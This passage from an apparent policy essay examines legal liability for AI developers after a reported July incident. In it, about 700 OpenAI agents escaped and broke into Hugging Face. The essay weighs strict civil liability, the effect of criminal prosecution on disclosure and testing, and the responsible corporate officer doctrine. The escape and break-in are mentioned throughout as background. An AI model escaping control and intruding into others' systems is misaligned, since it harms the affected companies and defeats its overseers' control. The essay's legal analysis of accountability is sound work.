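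This would be simpler to apply to the July break-in than the criminal proposals. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents broke in and what it lost, and nobody would need to discuss intentions or burdens of proof. But a lawsuit requires a victim who is willing to sue, while a prosecutor can bring charges without one. Hugging Face did not sue. It formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe thinks was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

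The compensation would also be small compared with the danger. Weil would address this by adding punitive damages when an accident shows that the developer risked something much worse, too large to insure. A court would then have to estimate how close 700 escaped agents had come to a disaster, and that estimate could be almost any figure.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill for strict civil liability in July. It would allow class actions, cancel contracts that make somebody else pay a developer's damages, and let attorneys general seek civil penalties, which would address cases where victims prefer not to sue. At the September hearing, Ohm proposed strict liability only for serious injury or death from an AI-related cyber incident (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). That rule would not have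 applied to Hugging Face. He also asked Congress to let consumers sue developers for losses when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Some lawyers think even these changes are unnecessary. OpenAI already faced a dozen lawsuits in August over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law could achieve much of what these changes are meant to (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

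Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's rule where compensation is the aim, but he would not copy it into criminal law. A conviction is supposed to condemn, and convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken that condemnation. Strict civil liability can coexist with a criminal offence that allows a defence. Careful and careless developers would then both pay for the damage, but only the careless ones would be convicted.

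### Whether prosecution would silence developers

Much of what the public knows about escaped agents comes from developers searching their own records. If those records could lead to a conviction, lawyers might advise a developer to keep fewer of them and search them less thoroughly. The same fear could discourage developers from testing a model's hacking ability, because a developer that never runs such tests has no log of agents escaping. Some of the most useful knowledge about the danger comes from these tests.

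How much testing would count against a developer depends on the offence. Treating agents as employees would expose a developer to more liability with every test and give it no credit for testing. Under Slabe's rule, a record of tests and prompt corrections is evidence for the defence, and a developer without one would have a weak case. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, honest testing would help to show that a developer had reasonable safeguards, but it would also prove that the developer knew what its agents could do.

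If California's allegations against OpenAI are right, voluntary disclosure was incomplete even without the threat of prosecution. According to 葉, Ohm told senators that no law required AI companies to report when hackers or hostile states exploited their most advanced models. Slabe cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who analyzed the new state AI laws and concluded that arguably none required a report of the Hugging Face incident.

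Lawmakers could make reports compulsory and protect those who make them. Since the 1970s, pilots in the United States who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule could protect a developer that reports an agent's escape within days and fixes the cause, unless somebody is hurt or the same failure happens again. Such a rule would have done little for OpenAI in July, because Hugging Face discovered the break-in and published it first.

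### Prison for executives

Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that Uthmeier has acknowledged Florida can't imprison a company and said his office was examining what executives had done. Many people see a fine on a very rich company as no punishment. But the reason for charging the company alone was that no individual's part amounted to a crime, so demanding prison seems to bring back the search for a culprit.

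Two Supreme Court cases provide a way to choose an individual defendant without tracing the harm to that person. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that repackaged medicines, some of which were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him, and in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) the Court restored the conviction, although he had not personally taken part in the shipments. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park, who was fined 250 dollars, said he had left the cleaning to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Court held that an officer could be convicted if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, but that an officer who was powerless to do so had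 a defence.

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors identify a defendant by position. Three teams may each have made a small mistake, but prosecutors can look to the person who had authority over all three. In Arizona, prosecutors charged the driver of Uber's test car. Under a rule like the one in *Park*, they would have looked to whoever could have put a second person back in the car.

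The doctrine could not simply be applied to the July break-in, because it developed around food and drug offences that require no guilty mind, and hacking requires intention. If Congress enacted an offence like Slabe's, it could add liability for responsible officers. The main problem would then be fairness, because an executive might go to prison for something they neither did nor knew about. Courts have usually accepted strict liability only where the penalties are light. In 2016, however, an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives who had pleaded guilty as responsible officers after the company's eggs gave people salmonella. For longer sentences, proof of personal negligence would be a reasonable minimum. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, under which an officer whose negligence causes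 a death can face up to 25 years in prison.

A statute could also require each developer to name an officer who must approve any test that runs without the usual safeguards. Prosecutors would then know whom to question, and the company could be convicted even if the officer was not. The officer would need a budget and the power to cancel a test. Otherwise a developer could hire someone to take the blame, and that person could truthfully claim to have been powerless, which the doctrine allows as a defense.
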